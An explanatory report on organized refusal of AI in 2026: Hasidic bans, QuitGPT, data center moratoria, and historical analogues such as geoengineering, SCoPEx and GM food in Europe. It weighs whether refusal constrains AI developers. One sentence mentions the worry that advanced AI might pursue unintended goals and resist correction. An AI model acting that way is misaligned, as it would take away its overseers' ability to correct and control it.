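# Organized Refusal of AI: Can It Constrain Advanced AI or Protect Those Who Refuse?

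## What it means for a community to refuse AI

Organized refusal of artificial intelligence (AI) is a group's joint decision not to use, build, supply or host AI, or to do so only on terms the group has set. It took several forms in 2026. In February senior rabbis of Gur, one of the largest Hasidic groups in Israel, forbade their followers to interact with AI systems, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). By May Euronews (2026) counted QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to give up the chatbot ChatGPT, among the anti-AI movements then forming. In November voters in North Berwick, Maine, permanently banned data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. Seven other Maine towns passed bans the same day, according to O'Connor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* (2026).

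A refusal community is a group whose members jointly decline a technology, or some uses of it, and have some way of holding each other to that decision, such as a rabbi's authority, a strike vote, a zoning ordinance or the disapproval of friends. People who happen to agree but have no way of holding each other to it are not a refusal community. Even in a refusal community, members may still use what the group has declined. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) described AI spreading among Israel's strictly Orthodox Jews while their rabbis warned against it.

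Few communities refuse everything. Selective adoption means accepting some uses of a technology and forbidding others under rules the group sets. Even the strict Gur letter is an example. Israel National News reported that it bars conversation with AI, even for work, but permits supervised use of tools that only produce an output, such as an image. A boycott is a joint refusal to buy or use a company's products, usually to make the company change something. A moratorium is a formal halt to an activity, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. In July, New York State stopped data center construction for a year, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026). The Los Angeles school district stopped AI use on school devices for the 2026–27 school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). A moratorium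 often binds people who never chose it, such as pupils, so it is poor evidence of how many individuals refuse AI.

### Abstaining alone, and having no choice

Most people who do not use AI do not belong to a community that refuses it. Some abstain on their own. Georgia Tech has published an account of "AI veganism", in which people give up AI, much as others give up meat, out of concern for the environment or their own minds. Others refuse AI only for certain tasks at work. O'Brien and Sanders (2026) interviewed Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, for *I don’t need help*. She uses AI weekly for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides because she spent time learning how. She is not accountable to anyone for that choice and could change it at any time.

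Other people have never had the choice to refuse AI. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish them from deliberate non-users in a survey of 1,906 Italian-speaking adults. Of the 373 who had used no chatbot in the previous year, 222 (59.5%) preferred not to or saw no use in it. The other 151 (40.5%) did not know that chatbots existed or did not know how to use them, and 70% of this group said that help with understanding and using chatbots might lead them to start. Only 32% of the deliberate non-users said they had no interest at all in future use.

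So even most "deliberate" non-users hold their position weakly. They include people who merely see no point in a chatbot, and a better one could win them over. The split between deliberate non-users and those who lack the skills is also uncertain, because respondents volunteered for the survey and 69% of them had degrees, against about 15% of Italian adults. The share who lack the skills is probably higher in the whole population.

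### What refusal might achieve

The stakes depend on the kind of AI. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors, including systems that could outperform people at most work. Researchers worry that such systems might pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction, that criminals or states might use them to build weapons or attack computer networks, and that a small group might use them to seize power. Some also fear gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as institutions come to run without them. AI safety is the effort to prevent such harms.

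Refusal could bear on those harms in three ways.

Refusal might constrain AI developers. A constraint here means a lasting change in how fast advanced AI is built, what is built or how it may be used, which would not have happened without the refusal. The last condition is strict. Protests against a data center don't meet it if the company would have cancelled the project anyway for lack of electricity.

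Refusal might instead protect those who refuse, whether or not it constrains developers. A family that keeps chatbots out of the house may prevent its children from becoming dependent on them. But people who don't use AI still face second-hand exposure, which is AI's influence on them through the people and institutions around them, such as a doctor who consults a model or a bank that scores loans with one. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026). A refusal community also relies on the law, defense, trade and services of a larger host society, and refusal does not protect it from a catastrophe that strikes that society.

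Or refusers might matter as a safety-relevant constituency: an organized public that decision-makers must take into account and whose demands, if met, would lower the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. A large and angry group does not qualify unless its demands would lower that risk.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A Hasidic household may protect itself well without costing any AI company a measurable sum. A wave of town bans could slow construction for years while residents still encounter AI at work, at school and in their news. A movement that loses every local fight and shields nobody could still elect legislators who vote for mandatory safety tests. Even a boycott that takes substantial business from a developer probably leaves everyone slightly less safe if the customers move to a less careful one.

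### Leverage and substitution

Whether a refusal constrains anyone depends on leverage and substitution. Leverage is the power a group has because others need what it withholds. Substitution means turning to another customer, worker, data source, site or country for what the group withholds. A group has less leverage when substitution is easier.

If one million people leave a service with a billion users, the company loses 0.1 percent of its users. It loses a larger share of its revenue if those people were paying customers, but new users may replace them within a month. If a few hundred engineers refuse to work on a system that only they understand, the company may have to stop work on it until it can train others, even though far fewer people have refused.

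Substitution also takes time and costs money, so refusal can have an effect even if it finally fails. A developer that loses one site can lose months finding another. The effect need not be proportional to the number of refusers. The first town to turn away a data center may have almost no effect on the builder, because the next town is willing, but if most places with spare land and electricity refuse together, the builder runs out of alternatives. The effect of any group's refusal therefore depends on who needs what the group withholds, where else that party could get it, and how many of the alternative suppliers are also refusing.

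Refusers can withhold roughly six things. Five are familiar from older disputes. The sixth is attention to AI guidance, meaning the AI advice, answers or recommendations that people use to decide what to believe or do.

| What refusers withhold | Who needs it | Likely substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Money | AI companies and their investors | Other customers, business and government contracts, new investment |
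| Labor | Developers, and employers who want staff to use AI | Other workers, contractors abroad, AI itself |
| Data | Developers who train models | Licensed or machine-made data, copies already collected |
| Land and power | Companies that build data centers | Another town, state or country; private power plants |
| Votes | Legislators and officials | Other voters, or a higher level of government that overrules the local one |
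| Attention to AI guidance | Companies and institutions that want to inform or persuade people | Other users; for the refusers themselves, second-hand exposure |

Withholding attention differs from other forms of refusal because its value lies almost entirely in protecting those who refuse. A person who ignores a chatbot's advice puts almost no pressure on its developer, but may keep a habit of judgment that others lose.

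### How many people abstain, and why

More than a billion people use AI, and the number is growing, but many people still don't use it. In February 2026, 51% of US adults never used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. The share ranged from 34% of those under 30 to 77% of those 65 and over. Asked for major reasons, 60% of non-users cited lack of interest, 54% worry about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers and 29% not knowing how to use chatbots. Two thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and 40% of all non-users said "not at all likely". That last group is about one in five US adults, a reasonable rough estimate of how many firmly abstain, though many of them are probably uninterested rather than opposed.

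Other pollsters get lower figures for non-use. In Elon University's survey *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week. Growth between February and May cannot explain the difference, because Elon's figure for early 2025, 52%, was already above the 49% whom Pew counted as users a year later. Question wording and sampling must account for much of it. In Britain, the technology ministry DSIT found that 59% of adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in the previous three months. The decline in non-use is clearer than its level. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year.

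Principled objection to AI is easiest to see at work, where many employers supply the tools and lack of access often can't explain non-use. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and about half of them used AI once a year or not at all. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that in organizations that make AI available, 43% of non-users said they were ethically opposed to using it, compared with 25% of infrequent users, and 46% of non-users preferred to keep working as they do now. People could give several reasons, and these are shares of a subgroup, so the 43% doesn't apply to American workers as a whole. Still, a new product release is less likely to overcome an ethical objection than a lack of interest.

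More people limit their use of AI than abstain from it. In the British survey by King's College London, 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used. The most common reason was concern about privacy and security (29%), ahead of a preference for existing ways of working (22%). Members of Generation Z were more likely than Millennials and Boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. Dislike of AI is even more common. In an October 2026 poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% of Americans called AI bad for society. If 65% of US adults use AI weekly, as Elon found, then at least a fifth both think it harmful and use it every week. Pew's lower count of users reduces that minimum to 6%. On either figure, some people who think AI is harmful still use it, so polls of disapproval don't measure how many people refuse it.

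Losing control of advanced AI does not appear to be most refusers' main concern. The Gur rabbis object to a shallow, addictive friendship with a "non-living entity". *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the voters who turned down data centers in November were angry about utility costs and pollution. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that the most common ethical reasons scientists who program gave for not adopting the tools were environmental impact (25 mentions) and the practices of AI companies, including how they train their models (24). Artists often object to the use of their work as training data, and not only to protect their income. Only one of the queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) made a living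 mainly from art.

Some critics regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction. The manifesto *Stanford, are you awake?* puts surveillance, militarization, data centers and hidden labor ahead of "speculative risks". It also says that critique is not the same as rejection.

People who refuse AI for different reasons can still back the same law. But mixed motives also make it possible to satisfy refusers without making AI any safer. If residents complain about their electricity bills, a company can pay for its own power plant and then train the model it had planned.

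### The AI Resist List

The closest thing to a catalog of organized resistance is the AI Resist List, a public database that went online on May 20, 2026. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, launched it with the Distributed AI Research Institute, We and AI, and the Refugee Law Lab at York University, according to *Tech Futures* by Ruth and Meyers (2026), who both worked on the list. According to Hao's announcement, reproduced in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (spitevillage, 2026), the database contained roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight "Possible Futures", projects that build alternatives.

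The team sorted the entries by which of nine "pillars of support" each one puts under pressure: narrative, funding, data, data centers, resource extraction, labor, adoption, surveillance and policy. The scheme comes from an earlier list of ways to resist authoritarian governments. It rests on an idea close to leverage, that a powerful organization depends on the cooperation of many people, who can withdraw it. Another framework distinguishes resisting, refusing, reclaiming and reimagining, so it includes much that is not strictly refusal. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes a free library of more accurate pictures of AI, and residents of Quilicura, Chile, who posed as a chatbot for 12 hours and answered 25,000 prompts by hand. Neither withholds anything a developer needs. A Japanese union won favorable agreements after petitioning to make IBM disclose the AI data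 behind its wage decisions, but that concerned one employer's use of AI, not the building of more capable systems.

The *AI Resist List* shows that resistance exists in many countries and takes many forms, but not how often it works. Its home page describes a selected sample that is "not meant to be comprehensive". The team contacted every initiative before publication and, with one exception, included only those that consented. It also deliberately looked beyond rich countries, and nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from what Molnar calls the Global Majority. These choices are sensible for a project meant to encourage people, and Molnar doesn't claim that resistance always succeeds. But nobody can calculate a success rate from some thirty selected cases with no matching record of campaigns that failed. Doing so would require following each company after the protest ended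 to find out whether it gave up the data center or built it elsewhere.

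## What the history of refused technologies shows

Most AI protests are too recent for anyone to know what the companies did afterwards, but there is a record of what happened with older technologies. Researchers on two projects have searched that record for technologies that people could have pursued but didn't. Both projects began as attempts to learn whether anyone could hold back dangerous AI.

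One is a set of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* examines when concern about harm to others can overcome a large, concrete incentive to pursue a technology. A case qualifies if some actor could have expected to gain substantially from the technology but held back because of downsides that would not have fallen on that actor directly. A firm that drops a product because it loses money doesn't count. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking other people, then choose a promising one and work through a set of questions about it. By October 2023 they had investigated geoengineering, vaccine challenge trials and nuclear power, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. A longer list of candidates they had not investigated included genetically modified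 crops, land mines and airships.

### Geoengineering and challenge trials

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate. The best-known proposal is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to send some sunlight back into space. No country does this, although Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

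According to Heninger, opponents of geoengineering worked at an early stage and so never had to fight at a later one. Until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments became the next barrier. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so government agencies seldom fund research on it. Environmental groups also campaign against individual experiments, working with indigenous groups where they can. Researchers had attempted two outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles since 2010, and neither had taken place. Governments are unwilling to act without field evidence that the risks are small, and they lack that evidence because opponents stopped the experiments.

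In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which is much faster than waiting for them to catch the disease. A study described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated that such trials could have gotten COVID-19 vaccines licensed one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. British researchers did infect volunteers, but only about a year into the pandemic, when regulators had already approved several vaccines.

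Hardly anyone protested against challenge trials. The refusal came from regulators and from institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve research on people. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts points to their incentives. A board will be blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not for deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. Old scandals reinforce this caution, and opponents still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US researchers left Black men untreated for decades. Challenge trials still happen, though rarely. PharmaVoice reports about 30 new ones a year, or 2% of all infectious disease trials, and the number is rising.

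It is less clear that anyone was strongly tempted in either case, which makes both borderline by the project's first criterion. The trillions of dollars in benefits from geoengineering would be spread across the world. Heninger estimates the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year, and finds the gain to an oil company marginal. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from selling their vaccines two months earlier. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty about who would profit to be the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

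### Maas's survey of restraint

In his Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, draws on a long list of candidate cases and briefly describes a few dozen. He separates technologies that arrived surprisingly late from those that people proposed and then deliberately dropped.

He distinguishes six reasons why some technologies arrived late. Sometimes nobody saw the opportunity, as with the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 after people had woven cloth for five thousand years. Investors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Taste helped gasoline cars displace electric ones in the United States, since buyers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine. Some rulers imposed bans, such as the Tokugawa shogunate's restrictions on firearms in Japan. Infighting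 among officials held up India's nuclear weapons program. Finally, early investment in one approach could leave another with too few resources, which may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades.

The deliberately dropped technologies are mostly weapons and state projects. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Maas attributes some of these decisions to treaties and fear of the risks, and others to cost, political instability or bureaucratic rivalry.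 He thinks public pressure or moral concern mattered in a few.

Organized publics therefore played a minor part in this history. Scientists enforced the taboo on geoengineering papers, ethics boards blocked challenge trials, and generals, ministers and planning committees cancelled most of the weapons. These people could stop a project by refusing to approve or fund it. Refusal communities like those that now oppose AI rarely have that power, so they have to persuade or frighten someone who does. In one well-documented case, a refusal community succeeded in doing this with geoengineering.

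### The Saami Council and SCoPEx

In 2021 a Harvard team planned to launch a research balloon from Kiruna in northern Sweden, in the homeland of the indigenous Sámi. David Keith and Frank Keutsch had started the project, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), to release a small quantity of particles and measure how they behaved. The first flight, in June, would only have tested the balloon and its equipment.

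The team had not consulted the Sámi. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organizations in the Nordic countries and Russia, heard of the plan that February from the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group, which were already campaigning against geoengineering, as Oksanen recounts in *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023). On February 24 the council sent its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* to the advisory committee that Harvard had set up to oversee the experiment. The council warned of catastrophic risks from the technology, objected to the lack of consultation and demanded that the flight not go ahead. Five weeks later the committee recommended suspending it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Geoengineering researchers have halted plans for a balloon launch in Sweden* (2021). The Swedish Space Corporation, which ran the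 launch site, then announced a joint decision with Harvard not to fly that year.

The council probably helped stop the 2021 flight. Other groups, including Greenpeace Sweden and Friends of the Earth, had written to the Swedish government and the space corporation weeks before. Oksanen concludes that the council's intervention contributed directly to the cancellation, but he worked from open letters and a public webinar, so he could not see how much weight Harvard and the corporation gave each letter. The sequence of events still makes his conclusion plausible. The committee would also have found it hard to dismiss the council's complaint about consultation, because part of its job was to judge how well the team had engaged with the public.

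It is harder to tell whether consultation would have allowed the flight to go ahead. Australian researchers got a local indigenous organization's consent for a cloud-brightening experiment at the Great Barrier Reef, and it went ahead with an observer from that organization. But the Saami Council's vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, objected to solar geoengineering itself. The council later got more than 30 indigenous organizations to support a letter asking Harvard to drop SCoPEx altogether.

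SCoPEx ended three years later, and by then there were other causes. The team told its advisory committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and in March 2024 Keutsch said he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* quotes him as saying it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". Opposition also went well beyond indigenous groups. The German newspaper FAZ (2024) reported that more than 400 researchers and environmentalists had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for scientists to give up such interventions. Shuchi Talati, who co-chaired the committee, wrote of "challenges across science and governance" in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*. Her co-chair, Sikina Jinnah, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that she and some other members would have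 wanted more public engagement before recommending a launch. So the Sámi's 2021 objection was still one of several obstacles when the project ended.

ETC Group (2024) called the closure a victory for civil society and indigenous peoples. That is fair for that one experiment, but the wider field kept growing. Harvard's own solar geoengineering program continues, as Shaw and Stock wrote in *An Update on SCoPEx*. In 2022 a startup called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulfur dioxide in Mexico with no committee, and halted there only after the government said it would prohibit geoengineering. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously rejected another outdoor experiment. One attendee at the meeting accused the experiment's backers of avoiding public scrutiny until they had already started, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024).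 Public refusal may have taught some researchers to keep quiet about their work. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that similar efforts are advancing in less visible settings while more money enters the field.

### Conditions that recur in success

Five conditions recur in the cases where refusal worked.

Some technologies need approval or resources from a few institutions that can stop them. SCoPEx needed a launch site, a university's approval and a funder, and a challenge trial needs an ethics board's approval. No small group of institutions can stop a technology that thousands of small workshops can adopt, like the textile machines that the Luddites broke.

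The people who could have built the technology stood to gain little, or only much later. This makes the AI Impacts cases doubtful tests of whether people can resist a tempting technology, and it probably explains much of the restraint that campaigners credit to their own efforts.

A past disaster helps opponents of a technology, but it isn't necessary. Opponents could often point to a visible harm, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study or the Fukushima nuclear accident, but scientists and campaigners blocked experiments with stratospheric particles before anyone had suffered from them.

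People who refused these technologies had respected allies. Opponents of geoengineering had the support of climate scientists, whose views influence what governments fund, and later of public figures such as Greta Thunberg. Prestige can also help a technology's supporters, as it did when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen argued for geoengineering research in 2006.

Finally, rivals held back as well. Harvard lost no race by staying on the ground, since no other country was flying such an experiment.

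| Case | Few stopping points | Little or distant gain | Visible harm | Elite allies | Rivals held back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | No deployment; research growing |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Yes | Yes | Yes, in older trials | Yes | Mostly | Late and rare |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Little grown there; common elsewhere |
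| Luddites | No | No | Yes | No | No | Machines spread |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Stalled in some countries |
| Tokugawa firearms | Yes | Yes, in peacetime | Partly | Yes, the rulers | Yes, while isolated | Long restriction, later reversed |
| Advanced AI | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Undecided |

These ratings are rough, and with six historical cases and five conditions, almost any pattern could be due to chance. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops suggest that refusal can succeed within a country while rivals carry on with the technology. That is enough for a local risk, but not for a system that could cause harm worldwide from wherever someone builds it.

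AI gets a partial "yes" in the first column because of its hardware. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (Heninger, 2023) notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, and that the computing power for leading models is expensive and easy to track. Governments have direct control over those companies, but rabbis, boycotters and town councils don't. If controlling hardware is the way to stop advanced AI, refusers will mostly have to work through governments.

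### How far the cases support the inference

Both research efforts started from technologies that people had held back, so, like the AI Resist List, they cannot be used to estimate how often refusal succeeds. They also cannot establish that the recurring conditions caused the restraint, since the same conditions may also have been present in many failures. In vitro fertilization, for example, faced religious and ethical opposition and depended on a small number of clinics, but it spread anyway. A proper test would start from technologies that people tried to stop, whether or not they succeeded, and compare the outcomes.

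Maas argues that the record is biased in the other direction too. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built, but they mostly forget the ones that were never built or later assume those would never have worked. He may well be right that restraint is more common than it looks, but nobody has counted the failed attempts at it either.

The effects of protest can be hard to separate from those of economics. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as risk, and a campaign against an unprofitable technology may get credit for a failure that the market caused. But opposition can also make a technology less profitable. Korzekwa points out that technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them, so a movement that blocks early projects keeps later ones expensive. Even when a company says it cancelled a project for lack of money, refusers may have contributed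 to that lack. For AI the effect is uncertain, since developers may be able to make a system more dangerous without selling it widely.

Many of the successes are also delays. The Harvard balloon never flew, but someone else may yet run the experiment. Heninger says most of his examples of global pauses lasted about 50 years, which supports a long pause on AI better than a permanent ban. A delay of even a few years could be valuable for AI safety if researchers used it to learn how to control these systems, but otherwise it would only postpone the danger.

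The hardest problem is that AI differs in important ways from most technologies that have been restrained. Maas lists features that seem to have made technologies easier to give up, including a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution in charge. AI has these features weakly or not at all. People already use it widely, and developers earn money from each generation of models while they build the next. By contrast, a taboo could suppress geoengineering research because few scientists had staked their careers on it. Because AI is general-purpose, a ban on one use also leaves developers many others to sell. Korzekwa adds that a nuclear reactor is easy to recognize while it is being built, but a data center training a powerful model may look like one updating a search engine. He also warns that if a single system could endanger the world,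 limits as strong as those on nuclear power would still be too weak.

None of this proves that advanced AI is inevitable. People who claim it is are also forecasting from history, and they usually test their claim no better, recalling the technologies that arrived and forgetting those that didn't. Heninger accepts that most technologies are never banned, but argues that frightening ones often are, and that the bans sometimes work. Only one researcher, in China, has genetically modified human babies, and the authorities arrested him. Heninger also disputes the common assumption that research driven out of one country will continue in another. Innovation tends to depend on a few clusters of skilled people and capital that are hard to rebuild elsewhere, so he thinks it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop its spread once it exists.

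That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Heninger wrote then that policymakers could not tell AI's economic promises from the hype around other technologies, but they have far more evidence today. Much of what he hoped regulators could prevent has since been invented. His point about clusters still applies to future systems, which only a few companies can build. Given the historical record, it is reasonable to think that people could restrain such systems, but there is little reason to expect them to succeed without a government's help.

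### Why organizations abandon AI systems

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) investigated why organizations decide not to build AI systems or abandon ones they have started. They first reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the reasons into six categories, from ethical concerns to lack of resources. One category, "stakeholder feedback", covers pressure from employees, users, activists and other affected people, whether or not the organization asked for their views.

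They then applied the categories to real cases from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In 91 of its 2,109 entries, about 4%, an organization had abandoned a system. A case could have several causes. Stakeholder feedback contributed to roughly half of the 91 (the paper gives both 45 and 48), ethical concerns to 81, and legal concerns to 37 or 38.

Organized refusal can account for at most half of the cases. The feedback included angry social media posts, expert criticism and newspaper investigations, most of which don't involve a group whose members hold each other to a commitment. The database also collects public controversies, so it contains many cases with public pressure and few that a manager quietly cancelled.

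To learn about systems abandoned without publicity, Chappidi and Singh surveyed practitioners. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 abandoned systems and five more that they thought their organizations should have abandoned but hadn't. Respondents cited development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, for 14 of these 17 systems, stakeholder feedback for eight, ethical concerns for three and regulation for one. The sample is tiny, and stakeholder feedback can mean that a client didn't want the product. But the survey suggests that outside pressure matters less before a system becomes public, which is when stopping it would be cheapest. Organizations had already deployed 77 of the 91 systems in the database.

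Abandoned systems also tend to come back. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the organization had only moved or altered the system. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software but continued to sell the rest.

Nearly all of these systems were specific applications, such as a chatbot for benefit claims or an algorithm for assigning teachers to schools. Their abandonment is little evidence of whether anyone could stop a leading developer from training its next model. Some abandonments may help such developers. In three surveyed cases, including one organization's attempt to build its own language model, respondents said buying from outside had turned out cheaper or easier.

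## Boycotts and refusing to buy

People who cannot veto a technology can still stop paying for it. When boycotters cancel subscriptions, an AI developer loses revenue immediately. Bad publicity works more slowly, as people who never joined the boycott choose another product or turn down a job at the company. Investors value a company by the profits they expect over many years, so even a small drop in sales can frighten them if they think a larger one will follow. Resist and Unsubscribe, an American campaign that began in February 2026 and urges people to cancel subscriptions with large technology companies, measures its impact partly in lost market value. When a shop, school or government department drops a product, it does so for everyone it serves, including people who never objected to the product.

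Europe's refusal of genetically modified (GM) food is probably the most successful consumer campaign against a modern technology, and shops played a large part in it.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

Scientists make GM crops by inserting or altering genes, for example so that a plant survives weedkiller. European activists had questioned the safety of these crops since the 1980s, but few other people took an interest until 1996, when the first large shipments arrived from America. That March the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and in February 1997 scientists presented Dolly the cloned sheep. Neither event involved GM crops, but press coverage of the crops grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% of the public in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

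The protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and others blocked ships or tore up experimental fields. These raids made research more expensive, and field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

Friends of the Earth also put pressure on supermarkets. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and by the spring of 1999 other major supermarkets and food manufacturers had done the same. This cost them little because they could still buy ordinary soy and maize, and their customers gained almost nothing from GM ingredients. GM crops saved farmers money but made food no tastier and hardly any cheaper. A chain that kept GM ingredients risked losing worried shoppers to a rival. Because a few chains sold most groceries, their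 decisions removed GM ingredients from the food of millions of people who had never joined a protest.

Supermarkets strengthened the political shift against GM crops, but governments had started to act before they did. In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Opponents of the crops had allies in government, including Green parties. In June 1999 five countries said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. This produced a de facto moratorium, and the EU granted no approvals until 2004.

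Europe's refusal of GM crops has had a lasting effect there. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. But the refusal did not stop farmers in the Americas from adopting the technology, and it did not keep GM crops out of Europe's food supply. European farmers still feed imported GM soy to their animals, and shops sell the meat and milk without a GM label.

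The EU has also begun to relax its position. Plant breeders can now use "new genomic techniques", mostly gene editing, to change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on rules that treat an edited plant much like an ordinary one if conventional breeding could have produced it. Seeds of such plants must be labelled, but food made from the plants need not be. Plants that have more extensive changes, or are edited to tolerate weedkiller, stay under the stricter GM rules.

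Scientists broadly agree that approved GM foods are as safe as other food. A boycott's success is therefore not evidence that the boycotters were right about the danger.

### Whether AI protesters could repeat it

The campaign against GM food gives AI protesters some reason for hope. It opposed rich companies in a fast-growing business, with worldwide sales of GM seed rising from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Activists won without huge crowds and without being able to point to anyone GM food had harmed. The first protests against the catastrophic risks of AI, in 2023, were also small and widely covered in the news, and polls already showed that the public was worried.

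There were also good reasons in 2023 to doubt that consumers could stop AI development. Developers were losing money and were not building for short-term profit. AI had too many uses for anyone to boycott them all, and many of the best models were free. On this view, a consumer campaign might still get a company to change a policy, as YouTube did in 2019 when it adjusted its recommendations after years of complaints that they were radicalizing viewers.

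That assessment still mostly holds, though the comparison now offers less hope. Monsanto was worth about $25 billion in the late 1990s. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed to go public at a valuation approaching $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). AI companies therefore have far more money to resist a campaign. They also have customers who would miss the product, a problem Monsanto's opponents never faced. The Next Web reports that ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in May 2026.

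One objection from 2023 is now somewhat weaker, because AI companies have many paying customers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic analysis of the AI market. A boycott of the company took off that month.

### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began over politics. Futurism reported that its organizers objected to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a fund supporting President Trump, and to the US immigration agency's use of a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT. The campaign grew much larger at the end of February, after Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and OpenAI then made a deal to put its own on classified military networks.

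In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, the campaign's organizers demand that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. They also want the company to bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They do not ask OpenAI to build more slowly or to test its models for dangerous abilities, and they say, "We are not an anti-AI movement." The campaign also has little hold over its supporters, who mostly pledge on a website.

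The number of supporters depends on who is counted. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* gave an early figure of 17,000 people who had pledged to cancel or said they already had. By March 2 the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million, but this included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website (Euronews, 2026). In the Psst.org interview the organizers gave a total of 4.5 million, which also included social media followers and petition signers.

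The number of cancellations is much smaller and less certain. MediaPost reported, from the campaign's website, that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. The organizers later estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, which Psst.org did not verify. The larger figure may include other actions miscounted as cancellations. If 200,000 is right, OpenAI lost 0.4% of its subscribers to QuitGPT. At $20 a month each, those subscribers would have paid $48 million a year, or about 0.2% of the $25 billion in annualized revenue that *The Inference Bottleneck* gives for that February.

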